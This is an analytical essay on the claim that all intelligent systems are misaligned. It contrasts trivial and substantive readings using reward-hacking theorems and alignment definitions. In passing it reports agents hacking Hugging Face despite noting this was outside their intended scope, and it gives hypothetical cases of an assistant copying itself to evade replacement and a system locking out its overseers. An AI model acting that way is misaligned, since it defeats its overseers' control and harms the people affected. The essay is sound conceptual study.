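# Are all intelligent systems misaligned? The trivial and the substantive reading of the claim

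## The claim and the words it uses

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims people have for them. Researchers call a system misaligned when it fails to pursue those aims, but they disagree about what kind of failure counts and how large it must be. A recurring claim in discussions of alignment is that all intelligent systems are misaligned, not just AI systems. On this view, humans are misaligned with the evolutionary process that produced them, managers with the owners who hired them, and AI systems with the companies that train them.

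In June 2022, a user named Ozyrus asked on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, whether a person, company or government with godlike powers would be as dangerous as an artificial system with the same powers. One answer to the post, *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non-AI agents?*, stated the claim plainly, calling the misalignment problem "universal". Its writer argued that politicians, laws and credit score systems are all misaligned to some degree with the goals of the people who created them or gave them power. In the writer's view, AI differs because of how powerful it may become. Even a tiny misalignment in an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) would be enough to endanger humanity, and the writer thought such systems were "doomed" to have one.

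Similar statements turn up elsewhere, usually in passing. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described misalignment as "a structural property of any high-dimensional system" under shifting constraints, with drift as the normal condition. A commenter on another forum discussion, *Current ML systems, like LLMs, probably possess primitive agency at best*, said that humans "are not aligned" either, since they often deceive one another, and that people know how to control such creatures as long as none of them has far more power than the rest.

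*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* starts from much the same observation, that agents in nature have divergent goals, but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that such agents mostly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, and its author sees no reason to expect otherwise of humans and AGI. If the same premise can support both alarm and reassurance, the conclusions must depend mostly on what each writer means by "misaligned" and what each adds to the premise.

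### Alignment as a relation

A system is aligned or misaligned only relative to a target, which may be an instruction, an intention or a set of values. The target belongs to a designer, meaning whoever or whatever builds, trains or appoints the system. A company that trains a language model is a designer, and so are shareholders who appoint a chief executive. Evolution intends nothing, so whether it counts as a designer is disputed.

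A claim of misalignment that leaves out the target is hard to assess, because a system can match one target and miss another. A chatbot can follow its developer's instruction literally and defeat the intention behind it, or serve that intention perfectly and still harm the public. The target can also change partway through an argument, as it does in the LessWrong answer. The writer first describes politicians and credit scores as misaligned with the people who created or empowered them. A few sentences later, the writer tells readers that they are "slightly misaligned with the goals of the rest of humanity", and asks them to imagine having near-infinite power. But the rest of humanity did not design the reader, and it has no single set of goals for anyone to match.

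A reply in the same discussion made this objection. The writer was evidently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, since he named "Paul Christiano" as perhaps the only thing he was aligned with. He wrote that humanity is not the right type of thing to be aligned with. He liked to think of himself as a nice person whom the world should be happy to empower, but he didn't call that alignment, because the field aims at something much stronger. By that standard, almost all people, including decent ones, are misaligned with each other, and it would be odd to find that alarming.

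The remaining terms can be defined with an example. Suppose an education ministry wants children to read well. It cannot check every child's reading directly, so it sets an annual test and ties each school's funding to the scores. Good reading is the target. The test score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target, used by the ministry to judge and reward schools. A school looks for ways to raise its scores, so it sets more practice papers, teaches less history, and gives extra lessons to pupils just below the pass mark. The school is an optimizer, a system that searches for options that score high on some objective. After three years, scores have risen a good deal, but the children read about as well as before. The gap between how well the ministry wanted them to read and how well they read is a shortfall. The term covers any such gap, whatever its cause.

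Such a shortfall can have different causes, though, and the differences matter. If a flood had closed the school for a term, the ministry would have seen a shortfall in reading, but nobody would suspect the teachers of wanting anything other than good readers. Or the teachers may care about reading and drill for the test only to keep the school open, and then they will go back to books as soon as the ministry scraps the test. But if the staff had come to care about scores as such, they would turn down a method that improved reading and left scores unchanged. If the ministry abolished the reading test, they would move on to whatever it measured next.

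Only this last school has a goal that differs from the ministry's. A goal is what a system steers towards across varied situations, not what happens to result. An observer has to see the system in more than one situation to identify its goal, because while the test is in force, schools that drill reluctantly and schools that love scores show the same rising scores and the same lack of improvement in reading.

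Some entries on the LessWrong list have no goals in this sense. A credit score is the output of a formula, and a law does not search for anything. Calling them misaligned can only mean that they produce a shortfall.

### Two readings

"Every intelligent system is misaligned" can mean two things. On the trivial reading, every intelligent system falls short of its designer's aims to some degree. On the substantive reading, optimizers reliably acquire goals that diverge from their designers' aims in a systematic and consequential way.

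The flooded school is enough to confirm the trivial reading, and so is a school that did everything right except with one pupil. For the substantive reading to be true, the system must have a goal of its own that differs from the target, the difference must lead to something the designer would mind, and this must generally happen when someone builds or trains an optimizer. One school that pursued scores as its own goal would be an example of this, but not evidence that it is common.

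Arguments about AI risk depend on which of these is true. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a six-premise argument that AI could bring about an existential catastrophe by 2070. One premise is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The next is that some of these misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. If "misaligned" meant only "short of the designer's aims in some respect", the premise about difficulty would be true automatically, since nobody could build an aligned system at all. But the premise about power would lose its support. An assistant that occasionally misquotes a date falls short of its developer's aims, and nobody takes that as a sign that it will try to disempower anyone.

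One way to get from the weak claim to the strong one is the fragility premise, the claim that even a small difference in goals leads to a very bad outcome when a powerful enough system acts on it. The LessWrong answer relies on this premise openly, so it does not simply treat the weak claim as if it were the strong one. But it still leaves out a step, because the premise is about differences in goals, and a list that includes laws and credit scores establishes only shortfalls.

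Calling everything misaligned also makes comparisons hard to express. Later in the LessWrong discussion, one participant pointed out that today's superhuman agents, such as large organisations, consist of humans talking to each other, which greatly helps their "alignability". Another objected that humans talking to each other already show severe misalignment, and mentioned exploitation by the owners of big capital and how well YouTube chooses videos that people find hard to resist. The first participant agreed with all of this, but had said only that human components help, not that organisations "are all aligned". The objection was correct but did not refute the original point, which was about degree.

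### How one sentence can carry both

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called a sentence of this kind a deepity, a word he credited to the daughter of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. His account, from the book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, appears in The Dish's *Stepping In Contemplative Bullshit* (2013). A deepity seems both true and profound because it is ambiguous. One reading is true but trivial, and the other is plainly false but would be earth-shaking if true. An unwary listener credits the sentence with the truth of the first reading and the importance of the second.

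Dennett's example is "Love is just a word". Philosophy Talk's *On Deepities and Bullshit* uses quotation marks to separate the two readings. "Love" in quotation marks is just a word, like "table", while love itself is an emotion or a bond between people, not a word.

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, had earlier called the same device a "troll's truism": a mildly ambiguous statement that makes an exciting falsehood seem credible by associating it with a trivial truth. One of his cases is the thesis that reality is a social construction. Read literally, the thesis denies that a world exists independently of human beings. In a 1996 hoax article, the physicist Alan Sokal asserted that denial as if it were his own view, along with other standard postmodernist doctrines. After the hoax came to light, the literary theorist Stanley Fish replied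 that of course the world is real and independent of observers, and that only people's accounts of it are human products. Hardly anyone would dispute Fish's version, but Shackel objected that it was not what had made the thesis exciting.

Shackel's better-known term, the motte-and-bailey doctrine, describes the same manoeuvre on a larger scale. In a motte-and-bailey castle, the motte was a mound with a stone tower that was dark and damp but very hard to capture. The bailey was the surrounding land, where people wanted to live but had little more than a ditch to protect them. Under heavy attack the defenders withdrew to the tower, and they took the land back when the attackers gave up. Adherents of a motte-and-bailey doctrine similarly assert something bold, retreat to something dull and safe when critics press them, and return to the bold version once the critics have left. For misalignment,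 the bailey would be the claim that trained systems reliably come to want things their developers do not, and the motte would be the observation that nothing ever turns out exactly as its maker wished.

The saying that everyone is selfish has both a trivial and a substantive reading. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger is selfish if the word means acting on one's own motives, because she wanted to help and did what she wanted. So is everyone else, since nobody acts on another person's motives. On this reading the saying can have no counterexample, and it is useless as a guide to conduct because it applies equally to the donor and to a man who steals her purse. If "selfish" means caring only about one's own benefit, the saying could be false, and the donor counts against it. A defender can answer that she expected gratitude or admiration, but we can test that by asking whether she gave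 anonymously and whether she would have given if nobody were ever to know.

The two meanings do damage when they meet in one argument:

> Everyone acts on their own motives.
> Acting on one's own motives is selfish.
> Selfish people cheat whenever they can get away with it.
> So everyone cheats whenever they can get away with it.

Under the broad meaning of "selfish", the second line is true and the third is false. Under the narrow meaning, the third line is at least somewhat plausible, but the second is false. No single meaning makes the whole argument work. This is equivocation, the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. An argument about misalignment can easily take the same form: every system falls short of what its designer wanted; a system that falls short is misaligned; misaligned systems work against their designers; so every system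 works against its designer.

Spotting equivocation in a real debate takes more care, because the bold claim and the safe one often come from different people. In a later post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, Shackel insisted that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is not a fallacy, because a fallacy is a bad argument and statements by different people do not form a single argument. Someone commits the fallacy by offering the case for the motte as a case for the bailey. He did think it fair to criticise people who profess a doctrine and advance its bold part while relying on colleagues to defend the safe part. So a researcher who asserts only the trivial reading of the misalignment claim is not equivocating merely because someone else asserts the substantive one.

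Critics can misuse the ambiguity too. A commenter under Shackel's post quoted another name for the device, the "two-step of terrific triviality", and added that opponents of postmodernism exploit it as often as its defenders do, though Shackel doubted that. In the case of misalignment, a critic can show that "everything is misaligned" is a truism and then treat the whole worry about AI goals as a truism too.

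Calling the claim a "deepity" or a "troll's truism" also risks implying that its substantive reading is false, since Dennett and Shackel both built falsehood into their definitions. In Dennett's example, "love is just a word," the exciting reading is obviously false. But whether optimizers reliably acquire goals that diverge from their designers' aims is an empirical question, and showing that the claim is ambiguous doesn't answer it.

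## The trivial reading: no system fully achieves what its designer wanted

On the trivial reading, every system faces at least one situation in which it produces an outcome its designer would consider worse than the best one available. An outcome is available if the system could have brought it about by behaving differently. If a school could not have turned its pupils into geniuses, it does not fall short merely because they did not become geniuses.

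This claim is very weak because it applies to any system that would fall short in even one situation, including one that has never arisen. For example, it applies to a translation program that handles a billion sentences well but would mishandle one rare idiom. The shortfall can be of any size and have any cause, and the system need not have a goal. To refute the claim, someone would have to produce a system that does as well as possible in every situation it could face.

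A system that fully achieves what its designer wanted is logically possible, so the trivial reading is not quite a tautology. But the reading doesn't specify how close to the target is close enough, when the designer has to have settled on the target, or which kinds of failure count. People can answer each of these questions in a way that makes the claim true of practically anything.

### When only perfection counts

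English adjectives differ in how much of a property they require. The standard for "tall" shifts with context, since a boy who is tall for his class may be short for a basketball team. Kennedy and McNally's *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* contrasts such words with adjectives whose standard is an end point of the scale. "Straight" requires the maximum, so a rod is straight only if it has no bend. "Bent" requires only more than the minimum, so the slightest curve makes a rod bent.

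Their evidence is the inferences that different adjectives allow. A half-open door is open, but a half-dead plant is not dead. If the floor is wetter than the countertop, the floor is wet, but one rod can be longer than another without being long. A door that is not open is closed, but a door that is not large need not be small.

Kennedy and McNally wrote about English in general, so applying their analysis to the vocabulary of AI safety is a further step, but "aligned" seems to behave like "straight" and "misaligned" like "bent". A partly misaligned system is misaligned, as is a chatbot that is more misaligned than another, while a partly aligned system is not yet aligned. These judgments are less firm than the ones about doors, because researchers use "aligned" as a technical term and define it differently. But if they are right, any deviation from the target makes a system misaligned,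 and the universal claim follows from the meaning of the word and the fact that nothing is perfect.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Peter Unger used words of this kind to argue that every human being knows hardly anything, if anything at all. As Stoutenburg reconstructs the argument in *Unger's Argument from Absolute Terms*, a surface is really flat only if nothing can be flatter. Stoutenburg's desk looks flat, but it has small nicks and a slight curve, so strictly speaking it isn't. Perhaps no physical surface is. Unger thought "certain" works the same way, so that a person is certain of something only if nobody could be even a little more confident of anything else. He also held that knowing something requires being certain of it.

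The philosopher Fred Dretske replied that what counts as a bump depends on the surface. Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Peter Unger's "A Defense of Skepticism" [1971]*, quotes his example of an abandoned warehouse. It is empty even though it contains light bulbs and molecules, because these do not count as things when someone asks whether a warehouse is empty. Dretske called concepts like "empty" "relationally absolute". A company could similarly call an assistant "aligned" if it has none of the faults that matter for its purpose, such as deceiving its users, even if it occasionally misquotes a date.

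Stoutenburg rejects this reply. He argues that if one surface is flatter than another, at most one of them is flat, so a road and a mirror cannot both be flat. Kennedy and McNally suggest how a word can have a strict meaning and still be used loosely. Someone who says a large theatre is empty tonight, when a handful of people have come, may be saying something strictly false but close enough to the truth to be acceptable. According to a blog post, *Philosophical Relativity by Peter Unger*, Unger later came to think that "flat" has both a contextual and an absolute sense, and that neither is better than the other.

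The misalignment claim gains little whoever is right. In the strict sense, "every system is misaligned" is true in the way "no road is flat" is true, and a driver learns nothing about potholes from that. In the relaxed sense, the claim could be false, and anyone who asserts it has to name the deviations that matter and show that every system has them. Unger's analysis also still allows comparisons. He took "flatter" to mean "more nearly flat", so one system can be far more nearly aligned than another even if no system is aligned.

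Paul Christiano deliberately used the strict sense when he wrote on LessWrong that he was aligned with nobody except perhaps himself. In the same reply, he said that if he acquired enormous power, he would expect to treat many others with respect and soon pass most of it on. That forecast may be too generous, but it does not contradict his remark about alignment.

### When people choose the target afterwards

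People can also make a system count as misaligned by choosing the target after seeing the outcome. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces this problem to the word "intention". Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless people settle which of these they mean independently of the outcome, they can describe almost any harm as unintended afterwards, so misalignment explains every failure and no observation counts against it.

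Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, in 2000. Given what people knew and wanted at the time, its action might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm to society, a critic who judged only by consequences could call the system of 2000 misaligned, although nothing about it had changed. Such a critic might also approve of the system in 2010 but not in 2030, and Großmann points out that judging by consequences alone doesn't specify which time horizon to use.

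He compares the problem with negligence law, in which courts judge an action by what was knowable at the time, so a bad result does not by itself make the action negligent. Similarly, an aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one can happen to cause none. He proposes assessing a system against a target that people set beforehand.

No designer can list everything they want beforehand. The education ministry in the earlier example never told schools to keep teaching history, but it seems fair to say that it did not want them to cut history lessons to raise reading scores, because officials would have said so if asked before the test began. If they would not have minded then and objected only once historians complained, they would be judging with hindsight. It may be hard to find out what someone would have said, but old memos and guidance to schools often provide some evidence.

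In other cases, nobody needs to reconstruct what the designer intended. Großmann mentions the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classed this as a misalignment incident. One of the agents had noted that exploiting external infrastructure was "outside intended scope", but it went ahead because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing the same. The intended scope was in place before the attack, and the agents departed from it whether or not anyone was harmed.

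The phrase "the best outcome available" can also involve hindsight, because it can mean either the best result anyone could have aimed for with the information at the time or the best result as things turned out. A man who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives an 80 percent chance of rain, then carries it all day in the sun, did as well as he could in the first sense but fell short in the second. By the second standard, almost everyone who acts under uncertainty eventually falls short, however good their aims and reasoning.

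### When error and bad luck count

Suppose a hospital uses a program that recommends the treatment with the best chance of survival. A patient takes the recommended drug and dies of a rare reaction that no test could have revealed. The outcome fell short of what the hospital wanted, but the program recommended the treatment most likely to save the patient, as the hospital intended. If this counts as misalignment, every system that can fail through bad luck is misaligned.

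Researchers who study divergent goals usually want to keep them separate from ordinary mistakes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses trained systems that are themselves optimizers, with a goal that emerged in training and that no programmer wrote down. One example is a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well only because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. The paper explicitly distinguishes this robot from a system that has the right goal but makes mistakes.

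Hubinger and colleagues also describe an error that affects the goal itself. Suppose developers train a network on an objective too complicated for it to represent exactly. Even the best aligned version of the network will then contain only an approximation, so its goal will differ from the intended one to some degree. This is closer to the substantive reading than the patient's death is, because the difference lies in what the system steers towards.

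This still falls well short of the substantive reading. The approximation error is unavoidable only if the network lacks the capacity to represent the objective, and by their definition the two objectives remain approximately the same. They expect larger networks to have less of this problem, though larger networks may also be more likely to become optimizers. The argument doesn't imply that the designer would mind the difference or even notice it.

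### A theorem about imperfect proxies

The trivial reading has a mathematical counterpart in work on reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a proxy and badly on the target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider systems that learn by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its value J is the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. Let J₁ be the value according to the proxy and J₂ the value according to the true reward, which stands for the target. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

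> J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, a switch from π to π′ would raise the proxy score and make things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward covers only the attic, the pair is hackable. Cleaning just the attic earns the robot 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning just the other two rooms earns the robot nothing and is worth 2 to the owner. But if the reward covers the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the owner's values. The proxy is incomplete, but increasing it can never leave the owner worse off.

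This proxy stops being harmless once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic as well earns less, 0.5 on average, but is worth more to the owner, 1.5 on average.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens quite generally. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a policy together with every sufficiently slight variation on it. If neither the proxy nor the target gives all the policies in such a set the same value, the proxy is hackable unless it ranks them in the same order as the target. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that there are at least two actions, that every situation is reachable, and that rewards depend only on the current situation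 and action.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for policies that can depend on the past. If two reward functions are unhackable, some policy is best according to both, and some policy is worst according to both. Suppose a robot tosses a weighted coin at the start and follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the robot's value rises steadily from worst to best on both scales, so any other policy matches some λ on each scale. If a policy matches λ = 0.3 on the proxy and λ = 0.7 on the target, a robot with λ = 0.5 beats it on the proxy and loses to it on the target, which makes the pair hackable. In an unhackable pair, every policy must therefore match the same λ on both scales, so the two rankings are identical. For policies that ignore the past, the proof is harder and uses the geometry of how often each policy visits each situation.

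The theorem holds even when the set is restricted to policies whose proxy value lies within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin, or to policies that are almost free of randomness. For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that any true reward has a proxy that ranks policies differently, is not constant, and is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found that this second theorem needs an extra condition, which excludes only degenerate cases.

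Like the trivial reading, the main theorem establishes only that something exists, in this case two policies that the proxy and the target rank in opposite orders. The target may prefer one of them only slightly, and training may never come near either. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition also counts cases where the proxy falls while the target rises, although these are mostly harmless. A robot that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that leaves the plates dirty and solves climate change, but the existence of such a policy would make its reward hackable. They conclude that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built and optimized imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

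Under a less strict definition, a proxy can be unhackable, so calling one hackable is a claim worth testing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents this definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward. The proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. One of the paper's theorems proves that the reward functions its method repairs are not hackable in this sense.

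Error alone produces much the same formal result as a bad proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers a system that has exactly the right reward function but a mistaken model of its environment, and defines the model as exploitable if it reverses the true order of some pair of policies. On large sets of policies, this too is essentially unavoidable, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or ranks them all equally. The paper also proves that any such mistake can be redescribed as a fault in the reward, because some other reward function would reverse the same two policies in the real environment. A single bad choice therefore does not show whether the system had the wrong reward or a wrong model of its environment. However, some conflicts between rewards do not correspond to any mistake about the environment. The paper then introduces a tolerance for small errors and derives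 a planning horizon within which a system can avoid larger ones, so errors above the tolerance are not inevitable.

### Two programs that may not fall short

Perhaps some systems achieve everything their designers wanted. A sorting program takes a list and returns the same items in order. Programmers can write one with a machine-checked proof that it does this for every possible list. If the target is this specification, and the computer runs the program properly, no better outcome is possible for any list. Großmann, who denies that alignment in general is solvable, accepts that systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

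Noughts and crosses is a similar case. The game has only a few thousand positions, so a program can work through all of them and always choose a move with the best guaranteed result. Such a program never loses, and if that is what its designer wanted, it fully achieves the goal.

The sorting program and the noughts-and-crosses player are counterexamples to the universal claim, provided their original targets are held fixed and the machines work. A defender of the claim can point to real shortfalls, but most of them involve a new target. The person who ordered the sorting program may have wanted book titles in the order a librarian would use, ignoring "The" at the beginning. The noughts-and-crosses player may play any move that secures a draw, when another equally safe move would have given a careless opponent more chances to go wrong. If its designer wrote it to amuse a five-year-old, the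 child will soon be bored. A power cut may also interrupt the sorting program halfway through a list, but that kind of failure has nothing to do with what the program steers towards.

The defender could answer that neither program is intelligent. That seems fair, since neither ever meets a situation its designer could not have anticipated. An assistant that handles whatever its users ask will meet such situations all the time, and in some of them it will surely do less well than it might have. The trivial reading is almost certainly true of such systems, whatever their goals, because the world is varied and nobody foresees all of it.

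### What the reading predicts

The trivial reading predicts that anyone who looks hard enough at a system with open-ended tasks will find a shortfall, and it predicts very little else. It doesn't indicate which system will do worse, in which situations, or by how much. It applies equally to an assistant that sometimes misquotes a date, an assistant that copies itself to an outside server to avoid being replaced, and a firm whose manager flies business class at the owners' expense. A company that finds a shortfall in its own assistant can't tell from that fact alone which of these the assistant more closely resembles, because it would have expected a shortfall in any case.

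The trivial reading has a modest practical use as a warning against guarantees. A hospital should not believe a supplier who promises that an assistant will never give a bad answer. Großmann adds that even very rare failures can become numerous when people use a system millions of times. If an assistant gives 10 million answers a day and gets one in 100,000 badly wrong, it produces 100 bad answers daily. But this calculation depends on the failure rate, which someone has to measure. The trivial reading implies only that the rate is above zero, not whether the 100 answers contain misspelled names or wrong doses.

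The trivial reading also leaves open whether a system tends to fall short in the same way each time. A school that loses a term to a flood one year and half its staff to flu the next falls short twice, but nobody could predict the second event from the first. If the staff cared about scores for their own sake, they would put scores ahead of reading every year, so the ministry could expect the next shortfall to resemble the last.

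## The substantive reading: optimizers reliably acquire goals their designers did not intend

On the substantive reading, systems fall short because they have acquired goals their designers did not intend. This differs from an ordinary mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example of such a mistake, in which an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance. By contrast, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith) describes a hypothetical grid system meant to supply two towns, A and B, that sends electricity only to town A during certain kinds of storm because of a problem with its objectives.

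People who lost power could not tell which kind of failure had caused the cut, but engineers could find out. Shah's agent would reroute the power if engineers told it about the worn line, whereas Carlsmith's system would do nothing if they told it that town B had no electricity, because it does not aim to supply town B in a storm.

### What the claim has to specify

The substantive reading says that a system's goals diverge systematically from the ones its designers intended. Anyone who asserts it has to say how large the divergence is and how reliably a given way of building systems produces it. Suppose a phone company wants customer-service assistants that solve customers' problems, and trains them by rewarding them whenever a customer gives a conversation five stars. A critic claims that this training reliably produces assistants that pursue high ratings instead, and that this significantly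 harms customers.

Without the part about goals, the critic is claiming only that the assistants often leave problems unsolved. They may lack the current price list, in which case the company can fix the problem by supplying it. But an assistant that pursued ratings would use the price list to please customers more convincingly.

Without the word "systematic", the critic's claim could be true even if the assistants' goals differed from the company's in no particular direction. One assistant might cut conversations short and another drag them out, so across a thousand assistants much of the effect on call length would cancel out. A systematic divergence goes mostly in one direction, and someone who knew that the company rewarded stars might have predicted that direction before training began.

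The size of a difference in goals matters because some differences are too small for anyone to care about. An assistant might value stars so slightly that they affect its choice only when two answers are equally helpful. The critic would be right that the assistant's goal differs from the company's, but the company would have no reason to do anything about it.

Finally, if the critic claims only that this kind of training *can* produce an assistant that pursues ratings, one such assistant in ten thousand is enough to prove it. How often assistants diverge is a separate question from whether they diverge systematically, in the same direction. For example, only 3 assistants in 100 might diverge, all of them towards ratings, or all 100 might diverge, each in a different direction.

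The rate also depends on the training method. The company might get 3 such assistants in 100 when it rewards high star ratings, and none when it rewards problems that stay solved for a month. Evidence about star ratings therefore doesn't establish that optimizers in general acquire unintended goals.

Some researchers doubt that AI systems will have goals in the required sense. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider the objection that a trained system may be a bundle of competing heuristics that different contexts activate. They reply that training selects heuristics for their usefulness, so even such a system may act much as if it had a goal. They also expect very capable systems to plan, because planning is useful for many tasks.

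The substantive reading depends more on the pattern of a system's behaviour than on the mechanism behind it. An assistant has high ratings as a goal if its habits tend to raise its ratings on the phone, by email and in situations that never came up in training. If its habits favour different outcomes in different settings, it has no such goal, and the substantive reading is false of it, however badly it treats customers.

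### Definitions that leave out mistakes

AI researchers use both broad and narrow definitions of misalignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes one conception, "Task Reliability", under which a system is misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent possible outputs in at least one respect. This definition matches the trivial reading. Under another conception, "Takeover Avoidance", a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world.

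Jha and colleagues argue that the two conceptions can recommend opposite policies. Training a language model to make fewer things up makes it better aligned in the sense of Task Reliability. But a researcher worried about takeover may object, because greater competence makes a model with a bad goal more dangerous.

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but misunderstands an instruction or overlooks a side effect. The assistant is still aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Buying apples for an employer who prefers oranges is also aligned behaviour if the assistant was trying to get what the employer wanted.

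Christiano admitted that his definition was "extremely imprecise", in part because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to try. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what people want. Taken literally, this includes a system that isn't trying to do anything, although his example was an AI that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The substantive reading requires a rival goal like the one in his example.

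Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises specifically because of problems with a system's objectives. He says such behaviour is typically competent, more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation. On this definition, an aligned system can still do terrible things. If Bob wants as many paperclips as possible and builds a system, Fred, that wants the same, Fred counts as fully aligned with Bob even if it kills him while trying to make paperclips.

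Suppose an assistant loves apples for their own sake and works for someone who happens to want apples too. The assistant buys the right fruit, but it is not trying to do what its employer wants, so it is not aligned on Christiano's definition. On Carlsmith's definition, it does nothing misaligned until the employer asks for oranges and it buys apples anyway.

The claim can be trivial even when misalignment is defined in terms of goals. Carlsmith calls a system "fully aligned" only if no physically possible input would lead it to engage in misaligned behaviour. His examples include a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a bolt of lightning all hitting the same bridge in the same millisecond. A system could therefore fail this standard because of an input it will never receive. A "practically aligned" system needs to avoid misaligned behaviour only on the inputs it will actually receive, which Carlsmith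 says is what ultimately matters. The claim that no system is practically aligned is therefore much stronger than the claim that no system is fully aligned.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a research survey that governments launched after a 2023 summit, changed its definition of misalignment between editions. The first edition (2025) defined it as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions. They also write that a model is misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions.

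These wordings exclude different things. A single slip is not a propensity, but a model that regularly miscounts the objects in a picture has a propensity to behave in a way nobody intended. It would meet the 2026 report's definition, which refers to behaviour, but not its description, which refers to goals. The 2025 wording would probably exclude it too, since miscounting looks more like lacking a capability than misusing one.

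Shah and colleagues call an AI system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and say it makes a mistake if it does not know that its outputs will lead to such harm. They separate the two because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on an AI's mistakes as on human ones, while a misaligned system requires developers to plan for an adversary. But they use "knowingly" very broadly, to include cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias or where training has taught it to honestly believe that some harmful action is good.

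Definitions of misalignment also differ in the standard they apply to a system's goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) quotes two of them. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, while Leonard Dung asks whether a system's goals match the ones its designers want it to have. If a thief builds a robot that faithfully helps him steal, the robot is misaligned on the first definition and aligned on Dung's. The substantive reading is about what designers intend, so such a robot is not evidence for it.

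### Five claims of increasing strength

Between the observation that a system falls short and the prediction of a catastrophe, there are several intermediate claims:

1. The system falls short of its designer's aims in some situation.
2. The system's goals differ in some respect from those its designer intended.
3. The difference is systematic, so that systems built in the same way tend to diverge in the same direction.
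4. The difference leads to harm that the designer would mind when a competent system acts on it.
5. The difference is large enough to lead to catastrophe when a sufficiently powerful system acts on it.

The trivial reading is that claim 1 is true of every intelligent system. The substantive reading is that claims 2, 3 and 4 are all reliably true of optimizers. Claim 5 is stronger than the substantive reading.

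Thorstad's example of a very small misalignment is a system that places slightly too much value on situations in which people drink green tea. This goal is undesirable, so the system is misaligned on a goal-based definition and claim 2 is true of it. If every system from the same developer had a similar fondness for tea, claim 3 would also be true. But if the only effect is that the system recommends green tea a little too often, hardly any developer would bother to retrain it.

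Carlsmith's grid system satisfies claim 4, because leaving town B without electricity in a storm may do serious harm. But he points out that it doesn't threaten humanity's future, because it does not hack into other computers to gain more power or resist when people try to take it off the grid.

For claim 5, Thorstad suggests two much stronger notions of misalignment. In *catastrophic underweighting*, a system treats some kinds of human disempowerment as significantly less bad than it should. Suppose a system runs a country's water supply. The citizens would regard permanently losing control over their water as a disaster, scored at minus 1,000,000 points, but the system scores it at minus 10. It calculates that permanently locking out every minister and engineer would save water worth 50 points. By its own scoring, that is a net gain of 40, so it locks them out. It can do this without wanting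 power or disliking people, because it treats their loss of control as a minor harm.

In *rapid swamping*, a system values some other goal so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the disvalue of human disempowerment. Suppose a system correctly scores disempowerment as minus 1,000,000 points, but gives 1 point to every cup of green tea drunk, without limit. If seizing the world's farmland would lead to 10 million extra cups, the tea would outweigh the disempowerment ten times over. Capping the total score for tea at 1,000 points would prevent this. The amount must also be achievable, so a system that needed more tea than the planet could grow would not fit Thorstad's description.

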